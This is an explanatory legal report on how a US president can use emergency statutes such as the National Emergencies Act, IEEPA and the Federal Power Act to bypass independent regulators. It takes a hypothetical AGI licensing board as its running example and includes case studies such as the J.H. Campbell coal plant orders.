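# Emergency Powers Statutes and Independent Regulators: How a US President Can Act Without an Oversight Board

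## What independent regulators are and how a president can act around them

Congress often puts a risky or complicated industry under a commission or board instead of a cabinet department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission polices the stock market. Both are independent regulators, meaning federal bodies with their own statutes and decision-making procedures, whose members Congress meant to shield from presidential direction. Congress has also given presidents standing powers for emergencies and national defence, and some of these apply to companies that a regulator already supervises. A president can use them to stop activities that the regulator allows or force through ones it forbids.

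One idea for governing the most capable AI is to put it under an independent regulator. No US law has created such a board for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Whether a board could resist a president in an emergency depends first on what makes it independent.

### What makes a regulator independent

Lawyers have no strict definition of an independent regulator, so the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* starts from features that independent agencies often share. Four common features matter most in an emergency. Members serve fixed terms long enough to outlast the president who chose them, such as seven years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, and fourteen on the Federal Reserve Board. A removal clause lets the president dismiss a member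 only for cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The regulator has its own procedures, so its members must take the steps the law requires before they decide. Its own statute gives the power to decide to those members, not to the president or a cabinet secretary.

Regulators combine these features differently. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz (2013) compared federal agencies feature by feature and found a spectrum, with no line between independent and executive agencies. *The False Dichotomy of Agency Independence* (2014), a shorter version of the argument in The Regulatory Review, lists seven traditional features, including partisan balance and the authority to conduct litigation. The list of independent regulatory agencies in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* supports their finding. It includes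 the nuclear and securities commissions, but also the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor inside the Treasury Department.

Datla and Revesz concluded from this that a president may use any constitutional power over an agency unless Congress has validly forbidden it by statute, and that the label "independent" adds no further protection. If they are right, a regulator has only the independence that the text of its statute gives it, so anyone asking whether an emergency power reaches it has to start with that text.

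### The model board

No AGI oversight board exists, so this report uses an imagined one as its example. The board has five members with fixed terms. Its statute forbids companies to train or deploy an AI system above a set threshold of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into the system) without a licence from the board. The board has 30 days to review an application. It can also inspect companies and order a pause.

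The statute has no emergency clause, so it neither permits nor prohibits the president from setting the board aside in a crisis. The omission is deliberate, because the hardest legal questions arise when a broad emergency statute overlaps with a regulatory statute that doesn't mention it.

### Removing the members

The simplest way for a president to get around a board is to dismiss its members, which the law has mostly allowed since June 2026. President Trump had removed two Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of the causes in the statute. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, whether by issuing binding rules, deciding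 cases in-house or suing in federal court, and that the president must be able to remove the officers who wield that power. This reasoning applies well beyond the FTC. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 majority kept the for-cause protection of Federal Reserve governors because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the early national banks. That is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), although the Court left some questions open, such as the position of Tax Court judges. A board that licenses, inspects and halts private AI companies has no obvious founding-era precedent, so the president could very probably remove its members at will, even if its statute provided otherwise.

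A president who can fire the board and has months to spare may not need emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes at-will removal as a powerful tool for imposing policy priorities, and members who know they can lose their jobs may comply with the president's wishes before they are dismissed.

But dismissing the board's members leaves its statute in force. In earlier removal cases, as the Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter*, the justices struck out the invalid removal clause and kept the rest of the law. They did not decide in *Slaughter* whether every such statute would survive in the same way. If the president dismissed all five members of the model board, the law would still forbid training above the threshold without a licence, and nobody would be left to grant one or to order a pause. Replacements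 need the Senate's consent, and even five loyal replacements could waive only what the statute lets them waive. Congress can slow this route further. The Congressional Research Service points out that quorum rules and supermajority votes remain available after *Slaughter*, though they can make it harder for an agency to act quickly or at all.

An emergency order avoids these steps. It can go straight to the company and take effect the same day. Where members keep their protection from removal, as at the Federal Reserve, the emergency route matters even more to a president who wants to act quickly, because the president cannot quickly dismiss them.

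### Power from Congress and power that presidents claim

Most emergency power comes from statutes that Congress passed in advance. Three of them matter most here:

- The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 governs how a president declares, renews and ends a national emergency, and grants no operative power itself.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat.
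- The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets a president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defence, for most purposes without a declared emergency.

Presidents have sometimes claimed a second kind of power, which lawyers call inherent. They argue that the Constitution, by making the president chief executive and commander in chief, already allows whatever a crisis requires, even without a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before a strike was due to close them. The government conceded that no statute authorised the seizure. The DPA then contained a seizure procedure, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for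 the crisis which was at hand."

Truman lost. Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found this one in neither. Lawyers now turn more often to the concurring opinion of Justice Jackson, who had been an attorney general himself. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act in court carries a heavy burden.
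2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on the independent powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The act goes against what Congress has expressed or implied. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

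Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already legislated on the subject. It had provided other procedures for getting supplies and handling strikes, and Truman had used none of them. Under Jackson's reasoning, bypassing a procedure to which Congress had attached conditions counted against a president.

Jackson also explained why he preferred delegated power to inherent power. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 statutes that gave the executive extra authority in war or emergency, so presidents were hardly helpless. People could read those statutes and learn their limits, whereas inherent power had no such limits. Jackson suspected that the framers had seen how "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", and he cited Weimar Germany, where governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years. He concluded that someone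 other than the executive who uses emergency powers must control them.

Creating the model board would change which category a president is in. Congress has passed no licensing law for frontier AI, so a president who acts without a statute today can at least argue for the second category. Once Congress requires a licence, a presidential order to train without one would contradict an act of Congress and fall into the third. A president's lawyers would therefore look for an emergency statute and argue for the first. The board's defenders would answer that its own statute states more specifically what Congress wanted. The dispute would then be mainly about how the two statutes fit together, rather than about the president's inherent power.

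A president can win even in Jackson's third category, as *Slaughter* shows. Jackson had cited *Humphrey's Executor* as an example of how Congress could limit a president's power to remove officials. The Court has now held that Congress cannot restrict the president's removal of officers like the FTC's commissioners. It did not extend that holding to seizing or commanding private companies, and the majority cited *Youngstown* to show that a president is not all-powerful.

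A court victory may come too late, though. In the steel case, a district judge ruled against the government on 30 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June. By then Truman's unlawful order had lasted nearly eight weeks, close to twice the model board's full review period.

### Two directions and five means

A president can override a regulator with an order to stop or an order to proceed. An order to stop is a presidential or departmental order that blocks something the regulator allows. For example, the president would need one to take a system offline after the model board has licensed it. An order to proceed requires or permits something the regulator forbids or has not yet approved. The president would need one to put a system into military use tonight if the board were on day ten of its review.

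A president can more easily order a company to stop an activity the board has licensed than order it to proceed without the board's approval. A licence permits a company to operate but doesn't require it to. A company that switches its system off at the president's command breaks none of the board's rules, so the president needs only a statute that reaches the company. An order to proceed without a licence forces the company to either violate the licensing statute or defy the president. The president then also needs authority to override that statute. Both orders bypass the board, but it has a much stronger legal argument against the second.

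There are five means of doing either, and a president can combine them.

- Suspend the regulator's rules. The president, or an official whom an emergency statute names, declares that the licence requirement does not apply while the emergency lasts. The board stays in office with nothing to enforce. Because Congress itself imposed the requirement, the president needs a statute that permits the suspension.
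- Command the company directly. The order goes to the developer and bypasses the board. Truman's seizure worked roughly like this: his Commerce Secretary told the heads of the steel companies to go on running their own mills, now as managers for the government. A direct command can serve either as an order to stop or as an order to proceed.
- Move the decision to another official. The president hands the licensing decision to, say, the Secretary of Commerce, who could answer in an afternoon. The difficulty is that Congress gave the decision to the board. *Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the people who hold a power, which is a different matter from exercising it in their place.
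- Shield the company from liability. The licence requirement stays in force and the company breaks it, but the law protects the company from penalties or lawsuits. This helps only an order to proceed. It is a natural partner for a direct command, since it removes the company's best reason to refuse.
- Withhold information from the regulator. The executive branch classifies the test results, or refuses members a security clearance, which is its decision that a person may see classified information. The board keeps all its powers and lacks the facts it needs to use them.

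Withholding information is the least visible of these, and its effect depends on what happens when the board does nothing. Training without a licence is unlawful, so a board that cannot see the evidence can refuse the licence, and the company has to wait. But a licensed system keeps running until the board finds a reason to pause it, and the board may never find one without the evidence.

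## What declaring a national emergency does under the National Emergencies Act

Most ways of overriding a regulator require a statute, and many of the statutes that could apply can be used only after the president declares a national emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 bank emergency (Little, History.com). The Act ended all four and set procedures for future presidents to follow.

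A national emergency declaration only makes powers in other statutes available. In August 2025 President Trump had control of Washington's city police under a law that limited him to 30 days unless Congress agreed to more. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, explains that this would have failed because a declaration opens powers in 137 statutory provisions, none of which concerns the city's police. Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organisation that keeps a widely used list of these provisions.

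The same limit would apply to AI. If a president declared an emergency over a dangerous system, the declaration would not change the model board's licence requirement. The president would still need a provision that applies to the company or the board's statute.

### From proclamation to termination

The president declares a national emergency by issuing a proclamation. Section 201 of the Act, as reproduced in the legislation database Legislationline, requires the president to send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but nobody has to approve it. The Act doesn't define "emergency", as The New Republic has complained, so the president decides what counts as one.

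Next, the president must specify the provisions of law under which the president and other officials will act. Until then, 50 U.S.C. 1631 bars them from using any emergency power. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) treats this step as necessary for the proclamation to have legal effect. The U.S. Code lets the president add provisions later through executive orders that are published and sent to Congress. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025 and added to it on 20 April 2026 by signing five further determinations.

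After issuing significant orders, the president must index them and send them to Congress promptly, in confidence where appropriate. The president must also report the emergency's cost to Congress within 90 days after the end of each six-month period, so the first report can arrive about nine months after the declaration. The Act's reporting section covers orders and spending but doesn't require the president to show that the emergency still exists.

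Congress was supposed to make that judgement. Under the U.S. Code, every six months each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. In practice, the two houses have read this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. The emergency continues if they do nothing.

Once introduced, a resolution to end an emergency gets a fast track. The committee has 15 calendar days to report it, the full house has three more to vote, and the other house then follows the same timetable. This can take up to 36 days, longer than the model board's 30-day review, and a disagreement between the houses can add nearly two more weeks. The fast track is also only a rule of each house, which either can change at any time. In March 2025 the House stopped the 15-day clock for resolutions against the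 emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China by adopting a rule that no remaining day of its session would count as a calendar day for them.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. Some have lapsed this way. For example, the Brennan Center found no sign that any president renewed or formally ended the 2009 H1N1 flu emergency. But renewing takes little effort. In March 2026, Trump continued a 1995 emergency over Iran for another year with a short notice stating that the threat persisted (White House, 2026). Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that he had extended the energy emergency two months earlier without further explanation.

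The president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation, and Congress can end it by enacting a joint resolution. Officials then lose the powers that came with it, but ending the emergency does not affect pending proceedings or any rights, duties and penalties that arose earlier. An AI system that a company had trained under an emergency order would still exist after the emergency ended.

### How Congress lost its veto

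As passed in 1976, the Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

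Congress rewrote the termination clause in 1985 to require a joint resolution enacted into law. A president who wants to keep an emergency can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If all members vote, 146 representatives or 34 senators can keep the emergency in effect, even if every other member of Congress votes to end it.

Congress can still end an emergency by joint resolution when the president doesn't veto it. It did so in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 national emergency.

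### The border-wall emergency of 2019

Congress had repeatedly refused to give Trump the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. On 15 February 2019 he declared a national emergency there and invoked a military construction law. When an emergency requires the use of the armed forces, that law lets the Defense Department carry out building projects that Congress hasn't authorised. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, according to Goitein, and Trump told reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

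Congress voted to end the emergency twice, because the six-month review let members try again in the autumn.

| | Votes to end the emergency | Veto | Vote to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | 15 March | House 248–181, 38 votes short |
| Autumn 2019 | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | 15 October | Senate 53–36, 7 votes short |

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, cites the two override votes as proof that Congress was powerless to stop the president. That seems right, at least about ending the emergency. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats in March, about as much cross-party opposition as a president is likely to face on a signature policy, and the emergency still continued. Under the 1976 rule, the first pair of votes would have ended it within a month of its declaration.

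A change of president ended the emergency instead. Trump renewed it on 15 January 2021, Biden terminated it five days later on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in 2025.

### How many emergencies and how many powers

The Brennan Center counted 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Fortune (2019) put the number at 31 in January 2019. The oldest still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) counts 25 emergencies that have lasted ten years or more.

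Most of these emergencies support sanctions under IEEPA, which presidents of both parties have routinely used in foreign policy. Before 2019, only five declarations had relied on other statutes, by Goitein's count, and all five followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Using emergencies to get around Congress on domestic policy is newer and has become more frequent. Presidents averaged about seven declarations per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to an analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review, whereas Trump made nine in the first eight months of his second term.

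A president with 51 open emergencies may not need to declare another. In April 2015, Obama issued an order declaring an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and later presidents have amended that order several times. Biden made one of the amendments in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The cyber emergency was renewed in March 2026 and remains in force. So an AI company could be subject to an emergency order based on a declaration more than a decade old.

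Counts of emergency powers differ depending on which powers are included. Goitein counts 137 provisions that become available when the president declares an emergency. Michigan Public (2025) gave 150 for the list kept by Goitein's organisation, the Brennan Center, probably because that list also includes powers that become available only when Congress declares the emergency. Neither count includes all of a president's emergency powers. The president can use the Insurrection Act to deploy troops domestically, and can use most of the Defense Production Act, without a declaration under the NEA.

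For a regulator, it matters more how many of these provisions have conditions of their own. Nearly 100 have no meaningful restriction, according to Diamond, so the declaration is the only legal hurdle to using them.

### What courts will review

A lawsuit can challenge the emergency declaration or how the president uses it, and the second kind of challenge is usually more likely to succeed. Courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question for the elected branches to decide. They are much more willing to decide whether a statute permits what the government did. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), courts can review disputes over whether a use of emergency powers is legal.

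The Supreme Court has ruled against presidents of both parties for exceeding the emergency powers Congress gave them. In 2023 it blocked Biden's plan to forgive student loans because the emergency power he relied on allowed only smaller changes to repayment terms. On 20 February 2026, it held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not end the emergencies Trump had declared. On 24 March he renewed the one over trade deficits, which kept it available for any action that IEEPA does allow.

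Courts can do this kind of review only if the statute has limits to enforce. Diamond's example of a provision without such limits is a waiver in the Defense Production Act, which the energy emergency made available to Trump. The waiver removes restrictions on how the president can direct investment in domestic industry, and it requires only that a national emergency be in effect. Diamond argues that if a court won't ask whether the emergency is real, there is arguably no law left for it to apply.

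He wants judges to examine the government's reasons more closely when an administration has a record of bad faith, by holding evidentiary hearings and letting challengers obtain internal documents. There is some precedent. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the official reason was a pretext, and in 2025 a federal judge blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon after finding the president's determination "untethered to facts". Neither case concerned a declaration under the NEA, so a court would have to extend their reasoning, and a regulator's lawyers would be unwise to count on that.

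### Automatic expiry

The main proposal for reform would end an emergency after a short period unless both houses of Congress voted to continue it. Currently, an emergency can continue if Congress does nothing. The Brennan Center proposes a limit of 30 days. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin and Braver, 2026) proposes 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. The idea has support from the left and the right, partly because each side has watched the other's presidents use these powers.

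The case for automatic expiry follows from 2019. Opponents of an emergency now need two-thirds of both houses to end it, but under automatic expiry a majority in either house could end it by declining to approve it. The president could still act on the first day, which is the reason for having emergency powers. Congress would not have to define "emergency" in advance, because it would judge each case on its facts.

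A 30-day limit raises practical objections. A real crisis can last longer, and an evenly divided Congress might let necessary powers lapse during a pandemic or a war. If the rule covered sanctions, members would have to vote on dozens of emergencies that few of them dispute, and foreign governments would know when each might lapse. A president could also declare nearly the same emergency again on day 31 unless the law forbade it. Drafters can address most of these problems by guaranteeing a quick vote, barring repeat declarations and treating sanctions separately. Somin, for example, suggests a limit of 30 or 60 days for actions under IEEPA.

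Automatic expiry would protect an AI regulator less than it would protect Congress. A 30-day emergency lasts as long as the model board's full review, so a president with a suitable statute could bypass an entire licensing decision before Congress had to vote. Somin's limit would shorten that period, but a company can put a system into use in a day. Approval by Congress could also weaken the board's position in court. A president acting with recent approval from both houses would have a stronger claim to Justice Jackson's first category, where presidential power is greatest, although a court would still have to decide exactly what Congress had approved.

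No such bill has become law, and the termination rule of 1985 is still in force. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the problem in May 2023, recorded in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023). The following month Mike Lee, a Republican senator, introduced S. 1912, which would have required congressional approval of emergencies. Its supporters included the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, but the bill went to committee and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In April 2026, Diamond expected Trump to veto any similar bill and saw almost no chance of legislation for the next three years.

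### Questions to ask of any declaration

Anyone who has to judge whether a declaration reaches a regulator can work through these questions:

1. Which provisions of law has the president named, and in which published order? Under section 1631, officials cannot use an emergency power that the president has not specified.
2. What does each provision require besides a declaration? IEEPA needs a foreign threat, and the military construction law needs an emergency that calls for the armed forces. If the answer is "nothing", a court will have little to enforce.
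3. Does the provision permit this particular order and, for an order to proceed, does it also let the president set the licensing law aside?
4. Which emergency is the president relying on, and when does it next come up for renewal? It may be years older than the crisis.
5. What would remain if the emergency ended tomorrow? If a company has already released a system's files to the public, ending the emergency won't bring them back.

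## Laws that let an emergency set aside a named regulator's decisions

When an emergency is declared, it is often unclear whether a broad emergency power overrides a regulator's statute that doesn't mention that power. Congress settled this for a few industries, including communications, securities, nuclear power and electricity, by writing overrides specific to their regulation. None of these laws applies to the model board, and they differ greatly in how much authority they leave with the regulator. The electricity law has been tested at length since 2025.

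### Communications: the president suspends the rules

Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president the most freedom of the four laws. It applies to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. Under the U.S. Code, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or "other national emergency", the president may "suspend or amend, for such time as he may see fit" the FCC's rules for radio stations and other transmitting devices. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) adds that the president can close or take control of stations.

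The FCC has no say in the president's decision. A president who relies on a national emergency has to follow the National Emergencies Act's procedure, including yearly renewal. Beyond that, a court would have little to enforce, because the only test in the statute granting the power is whether the president "deems it necessary" for national security or defence.

According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the director of the White House science office would then let the FCC's existing frequency licences continue, but could modify or revoke any of them in the national interest.

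The power over wire communications is narrower. The wording that Congress considered during the Second World War requires a war or threat of war involving the United States. The power lapses six months after either ends, or earlier if both houses pass a concurrent resolution. After *Chadha* that resolution is probably unenforceable, which leaves only the time limit. A president might conceivably use this clause to cut a data centre's network connection, but it would not supply the licence that the model board had withheld.

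### Securities: the regulator acts and the president can refuse

In stock markets, the regulator holds the emergency power and the president can block its broadest use. *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 business days without anyone's approval. The SEC can also halt all trading for up to 90 calendar days, but only after it notifies the president and he replies that he "does not disapprove", so it cannot order the halt if he doesn't reply.

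The SEC can also change or suspend its own requirements during a market emergency. Those orders last up to 10 business days, or 30 calendar days with extensions. The president can end the orders early but can't issue them, and a federal appeals court can review them.

A president who wants the markets closed therefore has to get the SEC to close them. This protection weakened when *Slaughter* made the commissioners easier to dismiss.

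### Nuclear power: Congress declares the emergency first

Of the laws in this section, Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the president the least control over when its emergency powers are used. Once Congress has declared a war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend licences, recapture nuclear material or order a licensed plant to operate, if it finds this necessary for the common defence and security. The government must pay compensation for damage caused by recapturing material or operating a plant.

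A presidential declaration under the NEA isn't enough to activate this power, so none of the dozens of emergencies now in force has done so. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Act. Even after Congress makes a declaration, the commission decides whether to use the power.

The need to wait for Congress protects licence holders well, but it may be too slow for a crisis that lasts hours. A president who can't wait would probably look for another statute that doesn't mention nuclear licences, and the dispute would again be about how the two laws interact.

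### Electricity: the Energy Secretary orders plants to run

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary act without a declaration from the president or Congress. The Secretary must first find that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The Secretary may then order whatever generation or grid connections will, in the department's judgement, "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". States normally decide which plants open and close, so these orders mostly override state decisions, along with environmental limits.

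The law originally had no provision for a company whose federal order conflicted with a pollution limit. According to LexBlog, the owner of two plants that had received such orders complained in 2011 that neither the department nor the environmental authorities would say which rule took priority. The owner wanted protection from citizens' lawsuits, which Congress provided in 2015 with conditions. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts 90 days at most, although the department can renew it, and any breach must be limited to the hours needed to meet the emergency. A company that the president had ordered to train a system without the model board's licence would face a similar conflict, but would have no equivalent of the 2015 amendment to protect it.

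The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events between 2000 and October 2026 in which the department used this power, 23 of them caused by weather. The shortest order covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave in 2023. The longest series kept two Virginia coal units available from June 2017 to March 2019 while a transmission project was being built. Under its own 1981 regulations, the department expects a utility to solve its long-term supply problems itself.

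### The J.H. Campbell orders

In 2021 Consumers Energy announced that it would close J.H. Campbell, a large coal-fired power plant in West Olive, Michigan, 15 years early. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, which runs the grid across 15 states, approved the plan. They found that the replacement sources would more than make up for the lost generation.

The plant was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available, and he has renewed the order six times.

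| Order | Issued | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May 2025 | to 21 August 2025 |
| 2 | 20 August 2025 | 21 August to 18 November 2025 |
| 3 | 18 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
| 4 | 17 February 2026 | 17 February to 18 May 2026 |
| 5 | 18 May 2026 | 19 May to 16 August 2026 |
| 6 | 14 August 2026 | 17 August to 14 November 2026 |
| 7 | 13 November 2026 | 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027 |

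If the seventh order runs its full term, the series will have lasted 630 days, the same as the one in Virginia. But in Virginia the department was granting a request, and the need ended when the transmission project was finished. At Campbell, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operator had asked for help.

The Department of Energy argues that the region is short of dependable power. Its *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the sixth in the series, cites forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which assesses the grid. The forecasts put MISO at elevated risk of shortfalls in summer 2025 and at high risk over the next five years, as data centres add demand and older plants retire. MISO declared an energy emergency during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the department said that Campbell ran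 at over 650 megawatts every day before and during that storm.

The most persuasive part of this argument is that a closed coal plant loses its staff, permits and contracts, so nobody can switch it back on when the shortage arrives.

The rest of the department's case is weaker. It treats Campbell's output from January to May 2026 as evidence that the region needs the plant. That output was about 28% of what a plant of its size could have produced, and it shows that Campbell sold power but doesn't prove that it prevented a blackout. The department also predicts in the order that the emergency will probably continue "in subsequent years", which makes the emergency sound more like a planning problem. The Department of Energy (2025) had answered objections to the first order by pointing to rising summer demand and saying that it had limited the order's duration to match.

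RTO Insider reported that half the members of the Organization of MISO States, which represents the region's state regulators, challenged the first order. Michigan's attorney general, Nessel (2026), was still asking the department to reconsider by the fifth. Wisconsin's governor, Evers (2026), called the use of section 202(c) in the Midwest a misuse of emergency authority.

The cost is also in dispute, and the published figures don't fit together:

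- In February 2026, Cook (2026), in *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M*, put the losses above $135 million.
- In May the company's lawyer told the appeals court that net costs were $43 million so far, according to Canary Media.
- By November the company said that it had spent more than $300 million, as Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reported. Environmental groups' estimate of over $600,000 a day comes to roughly the same total.

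Probably only some of the figures subtract what the plant earns from selling electricity, but that doesn't obviously explain why the May figure is so much lower than the February one.

According to Utility Dive, customers across MISO's northern and central regions pay for the emergency order because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission refused to limit the costs to Michigan. The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission objected that those regions did not benefit equally. Consumers Energy joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs, and a company that expects reimbursement has much less reason to fight an emergency order.

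### The appeals court's ruling

On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court set aside the first Campbell order. The three judges were unanimous, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026). Judge Pillard wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) applies only when an electricity shortage threatens serious harm and the department itself, not the states, must act immediately.

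The court had two main reasons besides the wording. First, the two subsections before 202(c) deal with voluntary planning and with federal orders that a state or utility has requested, so Congress probably meant the emergency power as a last resort. Second, states have regulated their own power plants for almost a century, and the department's reading would let the Secretary choose a state's power sources and ignore its planning process.

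The model board's lawyers could argue that Congress gave the board the job of planning for AI risks, and that an emergency power should apply only where the board can't or won't act. They couldn't use the argument about states, because the board would be a federal body.

The ruling also came late, nearly 16 months after Wright issued the first order and more than a year after that order expired. Anyone who objects to an order must first ask the department to reconsider, and the request legally counts as denied if the department doesn't answer within 30 days. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026) for the fifth order is dated 20 July, less than four weeks before that order expired.

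Two months later Wright issued the seventh order. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, describes this as defiance. The legal position is less clear, because the court had set aside only the first order, and an appeals ruling normally doesn't take effect until the court has dealt with any request for rehearing. The department has asked the full court to rehear the case, and a coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). By mid-November the court had not said whether it would rehear the case.

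Two bills in Congress would narrow the power. S. 4337 would let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. H.R. 7977 would allow orders only for an emergency that exists or will occur within six months, and would apply the 90-day limit to every order. A limit on duration would not have stopped the Campbell series unless it also restricted renewals.

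### How the energy emergency relates to these orders

The Campbell orders do not depend on Executive Order 14156, which declared an energy emergency in January 2025, four months before the first of them. The sixth order takes its authority from section 202(c) and from the 1977 law that moved that power to the Energy Department. It cites Executive Order 14156 only as background, to show how seriously the president views the supply problem.

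If Congress or the president ended the energy emergency, the Campbell order would stay in force. The emergency declaration also can't make an order lawful if it fails section 202(c)'s own test. The declaration matters more for powers that require one, such as the Defense Production Act waiver.

A second order, Executive Order 14262 of April 2025, is more closely connected because it required the department to identify power plants critical to the grid and keep them available by every lawful means, including section 202(c). The department has since blocked retirements at six other plants, in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida.

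### The four designs compared

| Law | Who can start it | What it displaces | How long it lasts | Who can check it | What the design protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president, by proclamation | FCC rules | Radio: as long as the president sees fit. Wire: until six months after the war or threat | Congress, mainly through the NEA; courts very little | The president's speed and control |
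| Securities Exchange Act, section 12(k) | The SEC | Normal trading and the SEC's own requirements | From 10 business days to 90 calendar days | The president, who can block a full halt; an appeals court | The SEC's control over when to act |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | Congress declares, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides | Nuclear licences | As long as the declared war or emergency | Congress, by withholding the declaration | Licence holders, from a president acting alone |
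| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary | State decisions about power plants, and environmental limits | 90 days where environmental law conflicts, renewable | An appeals court, after a request to the department | The electricity supply, and companies that obey |

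## What the president can block under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The emergency powers over broadcasting, securities, nuclear plants and electricity each cover a single industry. IEEPA applies to any industry, provided that the threat and the transaction both have a foreign element, and it doesn't mention regulators. A president can therefore use it against a company that already holds every licence it needs. IEEPA is a strong basis for ordering a company to stop doing something, but it is much less useful when the president wants a company to do something a regulator forbids.

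### The tests a president has to meet

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the president to first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". If foreign spies stole a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it), the theft would easily qualify. A system that escaped its developer's control in Texas would qualify only if someone abroad had a substantial part in it. Courts rarely question a president's finding that such a threat exists, and the government may show a judge classified evidence that the challenger never sees.

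The president must then declare a national emergency over that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. To base an AI order on the 2015 cyber emergency, for example, the government would have to connect the order to foreign cyberattacks. The president must also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report immediately on each use of the powers, but the order can take effect before Congress responds.

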